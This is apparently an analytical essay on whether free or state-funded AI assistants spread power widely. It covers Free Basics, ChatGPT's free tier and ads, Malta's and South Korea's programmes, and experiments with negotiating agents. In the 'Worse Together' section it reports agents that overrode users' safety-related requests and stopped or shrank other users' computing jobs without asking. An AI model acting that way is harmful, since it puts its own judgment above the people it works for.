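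The countries that opened their markets may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that competition caused the wider service. Many licences also required operators to reach a set share of the population, so mobile coverage was not entirely voluntary. A mast also costs far less per household than a wire to every house. Competition widened service where the technology had made most customers profitable, as also happened with Swedish parcels but not with Swedish letters.

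Competition between networks also did little to limit the power of the companies whose services ran over them. Myanmar licensed two foreign operators in 2014, and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Millions of people came online. In 2018, United Nations investigators reporting on the violence against the Rohingya wrote that for most users there, Facebook was the internet.

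### Facebook's Free Basics

Facebook, now Meta, had its own programme for people who could not afford the internet. It launched the Internet.org app in Zambia in 2014 and renamed it Free Basics in 2015. Subscribers of a partner mobile operator could use a set of simple websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. The operator bore the cost and hoped that users would move on to paid plans. Websites had to meet Facebook's technical rules, which excluded video and internet calls, and their traffic passed through Facebook's servers. Facebook at first chose the sites itself, then opened the programme to any that followed the rules.

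In India, where Facebook's partner was Reliance Communications, Free Basics met organised opposition. Critics said that newcomers would get Facebook's selection of services instead of the whole internet, and that start-ups left out of the selection would struggle to reach them. Zuckerberg compared Free Basics to a public library, which he said does a great deal of good without holding every book. Facebook prompted its Indian users to write to the regulator in support, and a very large number did.

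On 8 February 2016 India's telecom regulator prohibited operators from charging different prices for data according to its content. It reasoned that operators would otherwise shape what first-time users saw, and that people who had never been online could not easily judge what they were missing. The rule applied to every operator and every website. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days but kept it running in many other countries.

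Facebook said that about half of the people who came online through Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days. The figure doesn't separate out those who would have paid anyway, a problem that also arises with Lifeline. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed mobile users in eight developing countries. Only 12% of those who had used free-data offers like Free Basics had not been online before. The survey also covered other companies' offers, so it is only indirect evidence about Free Basics. In 2017 testers for Global Voices, a network of writers and activists, tried the Free Basics app in six countries. They found few local services, poor coverage of local languages and extensive collection of user data.

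Neither study measured what happened to Facebook's rivals, and the fear that Free Basics would shut them out is plausible but largely untested. The terms alone still gave Facebook considerable power, because it wrote the rules for inclusion, could change them, and owed its users no continued service.

The Indian ban did not keep poorer people offline for long. In September 2016 Jio, a new operator backed by one of the country's largest conglomerates, began offering free calls and data, and it signed up 100 million subscribers in less than six months. Data prices collapsed across the industry, most of Jio's competitors failed, and a market of about ten operators shrank to three large private ones and a state-owned company. In 2020 Facebook paid $5.7 billion for just under a tenth of Jio's parent company.

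## How AI assistants are being offered to everyone, and who pays

About a billion people use ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count, and most of them pay nothing. Companies gave their assistants away in the hope of earning more later, not because of a universal service obligation. A few governments have since bought or commissioned assistants for their residents. The argument that universal access reduces dangerous concentration of power assumes that nearly everyone will have an assistant, which depends on someone continuing to cover the cost of free users.

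### Who uses assistants, and on which plans

Use of generative AI varies widely between countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates that 70.1% of people in the United Arab Emirates use it, against 5.7% in Cambodia. *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, reports those figures alongside gaps within South Korea, where 49% of large companies use AI but 29% of smaller ones do, and 40% of companies in the Seoul region do but 18% elsewhere. Microsoft sells AI, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference between countries.

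Other assistants reach similar numbers of people. Google said early in 2026 that its Gemini app had 750 million monthly users, and in May 2025 Meta claimed a billion for Meta AI. These counts can't be added to ChatGPT's to get a total, because one person may use all three. Meta AI also appears inside WhatsApp and Instagram, where some people use it without having looked for an assistant.

South Korea has the clearest figures on who pays. About 23 million Koreans, or 45% of the population, used generative AI in a 2025 survey, and the science ministry says 21 million of them rely on the free versions of foreign assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The remaining users, about one in eleven, pay or use a Korean service. The paying share may be lower worldwide. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a subscription.

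Free plans usually limit daily use and lack some of the newest functions. In December 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, access to dots, its always-on agents. Lacsina's *From finding deals to tracking bills* describes dots that hunt for houses and manage bills. Free users can ask how to contest a bill, but subscribers can also have an agent watch for the next one.

The premise of universal access therefore looks fairly safe for chatbots in richer countries, where almost anyone with a phone can use one for free. It isn't yet true for most of the world, and access to chatbots is weak evidence of access to agents, which cost more to run.

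### Company free tiers

Every free answer uses compute that somebody has to pay for. The money can come from subscribers, business customers, advertisers or investors, and OpenAI has drawn on all four. The technology site The Information reported that the company took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and used up about $2.5 billion in cash, which investors supplied.

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It said the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. By September it was extending them to the Middle East and North Africa, as reported in Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توسع نطاق خدمة إعلانات «ChatGPT» لتشمل منطقة الشرق الأوسط* (2026).

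Whether subscribers subsidize free users depends on the company's costs and revenue. Suppose a company spends 60 a year on training its model, 30 on answering free users and 10 on answering subscribers. By Faulhaber's test, free users receive a subsidy if the revenue they bring in, including from advertising, is less than the 30 they add to costs. Subscribers pay for that subsidy only if they are charged more than 70 in total, the cost of training the model and answering subscribers alone.

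| Advertising to free users brings in | Subscribers pay | Investors add | Who subsidises free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | Investors |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | Subscribers, by 20 |
| 35 | 65 | 0 | Nobody |

OpenAI's position in 2025 was probably closest to the top row. Its free tier was heavily subsidised, but not strictly by its subscribers, since their payments did not cover the company's costs. Google and Meta can pay for their assistants out of advertising profits from search and social media. That looks more like a cross-subsidy, but their advertisers would probably pay the same prices if the assistants didn't exist, so shareholders bear most of the cost.

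The bottom row is the most secure for users, because a free tier that covers its own cost doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to fund losses. It would be hardest to reach in poor countries, where advertisers pay less for each person's attention. Like the isolated farmhouse on the telephone network, Cambodian users could cost more to serve than they bring in, but they would have no regulator to make anyone serve them. OpenAI has no legal duty to keep a free plan anywhere, and it can lower the limits or add more advertising when it likes.

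### Malta and the Emirates

In May 2026 Malta agreed to give its residents a year of ChatGPT Plus. They must be at least 14, be registered with the state's online identity system and complete a free course of about two hours. They can choose a Microsoft 365 subscription instead. Min's *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* describes earlier but narrower deals, including one that gave all of Iceland's teachers Anthropic's assistant Claude.

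ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year at list price. The Miami Herald's *Sam Altman's bold new ChatGPT deal puts Malta ahead of U.S. citizens* reports that Malta has 574,250 residents, so a subscription for each would cost about $138 million. This is a rough ceiling, because it includes children under 14, who don't qualify, and omits Maltese citizens abroad, who do.

Use of the offer is far below that. After seven weeks, 15,839 people had finished the course and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000, fewer than 6% of the population, had finished. If all 32,000 had chosen ChatGPT, their subscriptions would cost $7.7 million at list price. Some of them were probably paying for ChatGPT already, which makes the cost per new subscriber hard to judge, as it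 is for Lifeline.

Malta has kept secret what it paid under its agreement with OpenAI. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused a request from an opposition member of parliament, Darren Carabott, to publish the agreement, saying it contained commercially sensitive information. He offered to show it to Carabott in confidence. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* notes that the minister's answer gave neither the value of the deal nor each side's obligations. By contrast, Americans who object to the telephone levy can look up its rate and challenge the FCC in court.

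The price was probably well below list price, as The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) says and OpenAI's deals with other governments suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI offered American federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and halved their usage charges, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. California's agencies now have similar terms, according to Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (2026). These offers cover government employees, not whole populations, so they show only that OpenAI will discount steeply to win public customers.

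The Next Web also explains what OpenAI stands to gain. Growth is slowing among people who will seek out a $20 subscription, and some Maltese who would never have bought one may pay to keep it once they are used to it. The offer lasts a year. After that, residents can pay full price or return to the free plan, and OpenAI has accepted no public duty to offer anyone better terms. Maltese taxpayers are buying a product for Maltese users, which is not in itself a cross-subsidy, though it could involve one if OpenAI charged Malta less than the extra cost of serving those users.

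Malaysia similarly uses subscriptions, but for a smaller group. It is adding 100,000 free AI subscriptions for young people after strong demand, according to Abd. Halim (2026) in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*.

Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates' agreement with OpenAI did not include free subscriptions, and that Plus still cost $20 a month. The country is often said to have gone further than Malta because news outlets reported in May 2025 that every resident would get Plus free. The Miami Herald repeated the claim for Emirati citizens a year later. The claim seems to have come from OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE, a data-centre project, which said that the country would be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Khaleej Times pointed out that this wording did not offer anyone a free subscription.

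The deal concerned the use of ChatGPT in sectors such as education, healthcare and government, according to Gulf News' *Is ChatGPT Plus free in the UAE?*. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi signed more such agreements in November 2026. Emiratis without a subscription have the same free plan as people elsewhere. Yet seven in ten people in the UAE use generative AI, so a country can reach very wide use without giving everyone a premium plan, at least if it is rich and its government is keen.

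### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea's AI for All programme aims for something closer to universal service. From 15 December 2026 it is due to offer every resident a general chatbot and an agent that helps with public services, free and without usage limits. In Bahk (2026), *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, says that access to AI "should now be regarded as a basic right". Lehane of OpenAI had proposed much the same thing, but in South Korea the government decides what the right includes.

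The ministry also wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. One of its officials warned that relying on them too much could expose the country to price rises or outside control of the service (김, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동*).

Six groups applied and the ministry chose three. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) lists their members and models.

| Leader | How people will reach the service | Main models | Planned speciality |
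|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, telephone calls, text messages | Its own A.X K2, with models from Upstage, Motif and LG | Making calls for the user, issuing official certificates |
| KT | App, the Daum web portal, internet television | Its own Mi:dm, with models from Upstage and Motif | Finding and applying for public services |
| Kakao | The KakaoTalk messenger, telephone calls | Its own Kanana, with models from LG | Personal finance, tax and bill payments |

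Korean models must account for at least 80% of each service's model use, according to 박 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로*. At least 50% of use must be of independently trained Korean models, and at least 30% must be of Korean models made by another company. Foreign models are allowed only where no Korean one is suitable. The 30% rule should bring business to smaller developers such as Upstage, and it also means that three competing services will share a handful of models.

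The government has lent the three groups 512 Nvidia B200 graphics processors, the chips that run the models, to share this year. That is about one for every 100,000 of South Korea's 51 million people. From 2027 the state will also pay part of the running costs. According to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026), the science ministry's budget proposal sets aside 250 billion won for the programme next year, enough to rent about 2,000 of the same processors and serve about 10 million people a day. That comes to 25,000 won a year for each daily user, or less than $20, compared with $240 a year for ChatGPT Plus. Serving all 51 million people every day at that cost would take about 1.3 trillion won a year.

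The number of people a processor can serve depends mostly on how much each person uses it. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, uses an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 processor produces about 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second with a medium-sized model. Nam assumes that each user asks four questions a day, that each answer takes 500 tokens and that peak demand is six times the average. On those assumptions, one processor can serve about 72,000 people a day, while the ministry's own figures imply only 5,000.

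The ministry is probably allowing for larger models and longer conversations, which Nam also expects to raise costs. The table applies Nam's method to the 2,000 processors planned for 2027.

| Tokens per person per day | People served daily by 2,000 processors |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (four short answers) | 144 million |
| 28,800 (implied by the ministry's figure) | 10 million |
| 100,000 (an illustration of an agent doing several tasks) | 2.9 million |

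So the money looks like plenty for a simple chatbot but not much for a personal agent for every citizen, which the ministry has promised to start providing next year. At the ministry's ratio, the 512 processors available at launch would serve about 2.6 million people a day, though the companies are expected to invest in their own capacity. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the one in the benchmark, so the processors could serve even fewer people.

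Heavy users are expensive to serve, as remote customers were for telephone networks, and an unlimited free service will attract them. If ChatGPT and Gemini keep their daily limits and heavy users turn to the unlimited Korean services, the Korean operators could be left with the costly customers, like the incumbent in the uniform-price example.

The other doubt is how good the service will be. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that it would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid products, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). His reported remarks do not explain how this was measured. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that the domestic models still fell short of foreign ones in benchmarks and user tests.

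The government's plans suggest that it does not expect the free service to suit everyone. From March 2027 it will spend about 20 billion won on paid AI subscriptions for university students, bought jointly to get a better price in a market that foreign suppliers dominate. *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독* (안, 2026) reports that the government is paying because students now need a paid plan for advanced functions and some can't afford one.

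Of the three ways of paying, only the Korean one creates anything like a duty to keep serving users. Bahk reports that the companies must keep the essential functions free even after the state-funded computing power runs out. They may charge for specialised or advanced features, or sell advertising, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*. If the public money ran out, premium customers or advertisers would have to cover the cost of free users. That would be a cross-subsidy in the strict sense if premium customers paid more than it would cost to serve them alone.

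The duty is weaker than a telephone company's. It is a condition of joining a government programme, which a later government could let lapse. Nothing announced so far sets a minimum quality for the essential functions, so an operator could keep them free but let them fall behind. A ministry official has also suggested that, after an annual review, the state might replace operators that have very few users. That gives the companies a reason to keep people satisfied and the ministry influence that Malta does not appear to have over OpenAI.

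Users may also provide data in exchange for access. The companies will store it and may use it to improve their services, with users' consent or after removing personal details. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested that people who share records of how they use AI could receive a "data dividend."

### What free assistants do to the market

Early in 2026 the web-analytics firm Similarweb attributed about 65% of visits to AI chatbot websites to ChatGPT, down from about 87% a year earlier, and about 21% to Gemini. The concentration index fell over that year from roughly 7,600 to roughly 4,700, a little below the minimum for a market with two suppliers. The estimates leave out phone apps and assistants built into other products, so Google's and Meta's shares of actual use are probably larger.

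ChatGPT's early popularity did not secure the market for OpenAI the way Bell's largest telephone exchanges did for Bell, since people don't need to share an assistant to reach one another. Google, which could place Gemini in its search engine, phones and email service, gained the most.

People can also use several assistants without paying twice. SK Telecom's existing assistant, A., has more than 10 million monthly users, while the ministry counts all but about 2 million of the country's AI users as relying on free foreign services. Unless most people open A. for its streaming or other functions, many must also be using ChatGPT or Gemini. Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, reported in late 2025 that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant.

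New companies can still attract users. Pickle, an agent app from a Korean-founded start-up in Silicon Valley, reached 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days and topped Apple's chart of free apps in South Korea in late November. Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, attributes much of its popularity to its ability to make phone calls for users. Downloads show that people are willing to try a new app, which is easier than giving up an old one.

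Assistants that come with products people already use have an advantage that better technology may not overcome. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to ban other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through its business service starting in January 2026. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In 2025, a US judge in the government's case over Google's search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app.

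South Korea's programme rewards this kind of advantage. Half of the marks in the final assessment were for accessibility and plans to attract users, 30% for quality, stability and security, and 20% for helping the domestic industry. The winning teams include all three of the country's mobile network operators and Kakao, which owns the dominant messenger, KakaoTalk. Pickle has lost its connection to KakaoTalk, and the national railway has blocked it from booking tickets. Nam reports that companies restricting agents have cited responsibility, identity checks and personal data. These are reasonable concerns, but Kakao controls the messenger and will soon offer a competing agent with public support.

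Stored memory can protect a supplier that has fallen behind its rivals. Suppose a rival's assistant is worth 10 more to a user each year, but teaching it about the user's family, work and unfinished tasks would take effort the user values at 15. A user who looks only a year ahead would stay, even if the current supplier made its service worth nearly 5 less a year. KT plans to let its assistant remember users' interests, schedules and current tasks, if they agree. Anthropic and Google have introduced ways to import memories from rival assistants, which should make it easier to switch, though connections to bank accounts and other applications are harder to move.

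Free AI plans put pressure on companies that can't afford to give their products away. In late 2025 the Indian mobile operator Jio began offering subscribers 18 months of Google's paid AI plan for free. At about the same time, OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its cheapest subscription. These offers are less restrictive than Free Basics, since their users can still open any other website. But a local company hoping to sell an assistant for a few dollars a month would have to persuade people to pay while two of the world's richest AI companies gave theirs away.

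The Korean programme adds public money to that pressure, though it also gives three domestic companies a chance against OpenAI and Google. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, did not apply. It was reportedly worried about the tight schedule, the rule on using other companies' models and the limited return. It already offers free AI services and will compete with rivals whose computing bills the state partly covers.

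Based on the ministry's planning cost, serving 400,000 daily users would take about 10 billion won a year, which a well-funded start-up could bear for a while. Serving ten million would take 250 billion. A newcomer can match a free service while the newcomer is small, but would need a large investor or a way of charging by the time it became a serious threat.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of capability has been falling fast, which works against some of these advantages. Stanford University's AI Index calculated that answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of nearly 290, or about 19 per year. If costs kept falling at that rate, the Korean service's cost per user would drop from 25,000 won to about 1,300 won after a year, assuming users asked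 the same number of questions and got equally good answers.

An assistant of fixed quality could soon be cheap enough for a charity or a city government to provide. A company offering only last year's capability would have little power to raise prices, since many others could supply the same thing. This is the best reason to expect the first premise to hold for basic assistants, with or without government programmes.

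Bills can stay high even when the price of each token falls sharply, because people start asking AI to do more. An agent that works all day may use fifty times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a few questions. The newest models also stay scarce for a time, and Zuckerberg's planned auction would sell extra capacity to the highest bidders. Cheaper tokens also do not make it easier for users to move their memories and connections to another supplier.

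Lower running costs can strengthen the largest suppliers. Suppose a model costs 1 billion to train and 10 a year to run for each user. A company with 100 million users has an average cost of 20 per user, and one with 10 million has an average cost of 110. If the running cost falls to 1, the averages become 11 and 101, and the smaller company's average cost goes from five and a half times the larger company's to about nine times. The gap of 90 comes entirely from training, so an entrant can avoid most of it by building on a model that someone else has trained and released.

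## Whether using an assistant gives people more power

The access argument's fourth premise is that assistants strengthen individuals relative to institutions, and its fifth is that these individuals will check the powerful. Both concern power, the ability to get one's way when others want something else. Researchers have measured productivity far more often than power, though a few recent experiments in which AI agents bargain for people come close to measuring power directly.

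### Who gains most from the same assistant

In most of the early trials, AI helped the weakest workers most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the main ones in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, but novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, the weaker performers improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern among 444 professionals doing writing tasks.

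*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found the reverse in Kenya. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners and gave half a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp and the rest ordinary training guides. Over about two and a half months, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where co-author David Holtz teaches, the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones acted on advice that suited their business.

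*Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when they use it for tasks it does reliably well. It widens them when users have to judge which of its answers to accept. This explanation fits most of the results above. The support agents' assistant had learned from the conversations of their most successful colleagues, so novices could simply follow it, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves whether a price cut was a good idea.

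The newer trials mostly fit this account too. In late 2025 Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to read an email from an imaginary boss and several documents, then write a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around their average. Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.548 higher than people with less education. The assistant raised the better-educated group's scores by 0.834 and the other group's by 1.242, which cut the gap to 0.139.

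Less educated participants with an assistant beat better educated participants without one by about 0.7. When both groups had an assistant, the better educated were still slightly ahead, partly because they gave it more detailed instructions. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, and the gap between the two groups that had used the assistant widened again to 0.200. The less educated group kept some of its gain, so its members had not simply handed the work to the assistant.

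Studies of students are less encouraging. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a trial with 318 university students, found that those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge were more likely to question and direct the assistant, and they tended to gain more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that AI narrowed the gaps associated with grades and prior knowledge but opened a new one between people who were good at working with AI and people who weren't. The evidence on software developers is mixed. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains for the less experienced, while Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 developers, found the gains concentrated among the experienced.

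Even where AI narrows the productivity gap between workers, those who catch up may gain little power over their employer. Suppose a veteran support agent resolves 30 complaints a day, a new recruit resolves 20, and each complaint resolved is worth 10 to the company. Replacing the veteran with a recruit would cost the company 100 a day, so the veteran can demand roughly that much extra pay at most. If an assistant raises the recruit's output by a third and leaves the veteran's unchanged, that cost falls to about 33. The veteran loses most of their bargaining power, but the recruit gains little, because any other recruit with the same assistant would do as well.

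Recruits could still win higher pay if several companies competed to hire them. Their bargaining power would then come from employers' need for workers, which AI may reduce.

### When agents bargain for people

Bargaining over a price is a closer test of power than writing a report, because one side gains what the other loses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers tried nine models in both roles, then compared 39 deals that DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, closed with itself and with three weaker models.

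Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak agent earned 7% to 14% less. On a $400,000 house, a 2% difference is about $8,000. The sellers' loss may matter more to most people, because they are sellers when they negotiate their pay. Nobody knows whether the larger loss would carry over to wages, where the two sides know different things. The models are also long out of date, so the overall pattern is a better guide than the exact percentages.

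Weak agents also made outright mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, against under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed the budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to, and then accepted a price above the list price. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who rely on small models on their own devices while large merchants run much stronger ones in data centres. This is a drawback of gaining independence by holding one's own copy of a model.

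In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees traded their own belongings through Claude agents in December 2025. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy and got $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated with one another without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from one, in which agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

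People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, about 30% more than the $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

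The people with Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results. If participants were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the stakes were small, so people might examine a deal for a car more closely. But buyers rarely learn what price a better agent would have got them.

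This weakens the case that competition will keep assistants loyal and capable, because users who can't tell that their agent bargains badly won't know to switch suppliers.

Skill in giving instructions had little effect in Project Deal. Agents told to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices their users had set. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by contrast, participants wrote their agents' instructions themselves, and outcomes were, if anything, more unequal than when people negotiated in person. Some participants were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency". The results may differ because Claude interviewed Project Deal's participants and Anthropic based the agents' instructions on their answers, which would have reduced the effect of differences in how well people write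 instructions. If so, a good interview could protect less fluent users, at least from that disadvantage.

Giving people equally capable assistants may not be enough either. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the split of the gains varied markedly depending on which company had made the model, and that this could matter more than differences in capability. Two people could therefore get quite different shares even if their assistants were equally capable.

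*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes remedies that advocates of agents have suggested. Governments or companies could provide a baseline agent for everyone, or agents could carry credentials so that they dealt only with others of similar capability. A baseline agent would help people who now have none, but, like a basic broadband guarantee, it would set a minimum without stopping others from having better agents. Credentials would close the gap in capability within each deal, but a merchant with a strong agent would gain from refusing to use them, so somebody would have to make them compulsory.

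### Many agents acting together

The fifth premise requires assistants to help people act together as well as alone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to this in *Worse Together*, comparing groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served every user. They built 77 scenarios in which users wanted different things from a shared resource, and ran up to five recent models in each.

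In one set, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers had to fix and submit their work before a release deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends ordered food together or booked a trip. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. For the clinic, this is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding a new slot for the displaced patient.

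| What the users shared | One agent for everybody | One agent each, able to message | One agent each, after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everybody, in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's request about twice as often as the separate agents. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placing the order acted before the message reached its working memory. In roughly 65% to 77% of the groups, at least one agent overrode a request, for example by removing something a user had asked for.

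Groups also got worse as they grew. With Claude Sonnet 5 and a shared computing budget, 66% of agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. This looks like people leaving a job for somebody else, although the experiment doesn't establish why the agents held back. GPT and Qwen agents did act, but they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but that wouldn't help a researcher whose job had been stopped.

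These results are evidence against the idea that giving people agents is enough to make them an effective check on power. The agents did best when Paliskara and colleagues organised them by adding a leader with no jobs of its own, telling every agent which work mattered most, or blocking checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. Unions and tenants' associations do similar things with officers, agendas and rules about who may sign for the group. People who already belong to such a group could probably benefit from agents much more than people who don't.

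This evidence is indirect, however. The users in these scenarios were competing for something scarce, while tenants who complain about the same landlord mostly want the same thing. Nobody in the scenarios was trying to resist a more powerful opponent. The fixes were easy to implement, so ordinary products could include some of them within a year or two. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no leader when agents from different companies happen to meet.

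Using one agent for everybody also has a drawback, because that agent decides whose work goes first. The agent in the experiment had no stake in the result, but a company that offered to coordinate a city's agents would. The company could fairly say that a single system works better than many. Vail said the same about telephones, and Bell's customers lost their choice of supplier.

### The power of being needed

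Ordinary people also have power because others need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could add to this power or take it away. Suppose a company's workers bring in 1,000 a day and earn 600 between them. A strike costs the company 400 a day, the 1,000 it loses in revenue minus the 600 it saves in wages. The table ignores the cost of the AI.

| Situation | Daily revenue | Revenue during a strike | Effect of the strike on the company |
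|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0 | Loses 400 |
| AI doubles workers' output, but can't work without them | 2,000 | 0 | Loses 1,400 |
| AI doubles workers' output, and can do 80% of the work alone | 2,000 | 1,600 | Gains 200 |

Workers produce the same amount in the second and third rows. In the second row, the assistant more than triples the cost of a strike, which is the best case for the fourth premise. In the third, the company would be better off if the workers stayed on strike. A better assistant at home wouldn't help the strikers, since the company could use the same one.

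Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether those organisations stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that relies on income taxes has a reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, that reason disappears.

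Drago and Laine model their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than more diverse economies. A government that can sell oil needs a productive population less. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers, while AI could eventually replace the people who staff the economy, the army and the civil service.

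The oil states differ widely in how well their people live. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Autocrats who had taken power decades earlier still ruled both. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocracies like Oman provide generous welfare because they face credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a ruler whose AI could spot nearly every plot.

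Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti suggesting that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. An established democracy could therefore survive a large new source of income that doesn't depend on its people's work.

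Pensioners' political influence is another reason to doubt that power depends on economic usefulness. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who could strike or change governments on their behalf. No country has yet tested whether voting still gives people power when hardly anybody's labour is needed.

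Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks people could keep the vote but lose most of the power it gives them. In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a future United States that still holds elections, but where parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over state payments. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

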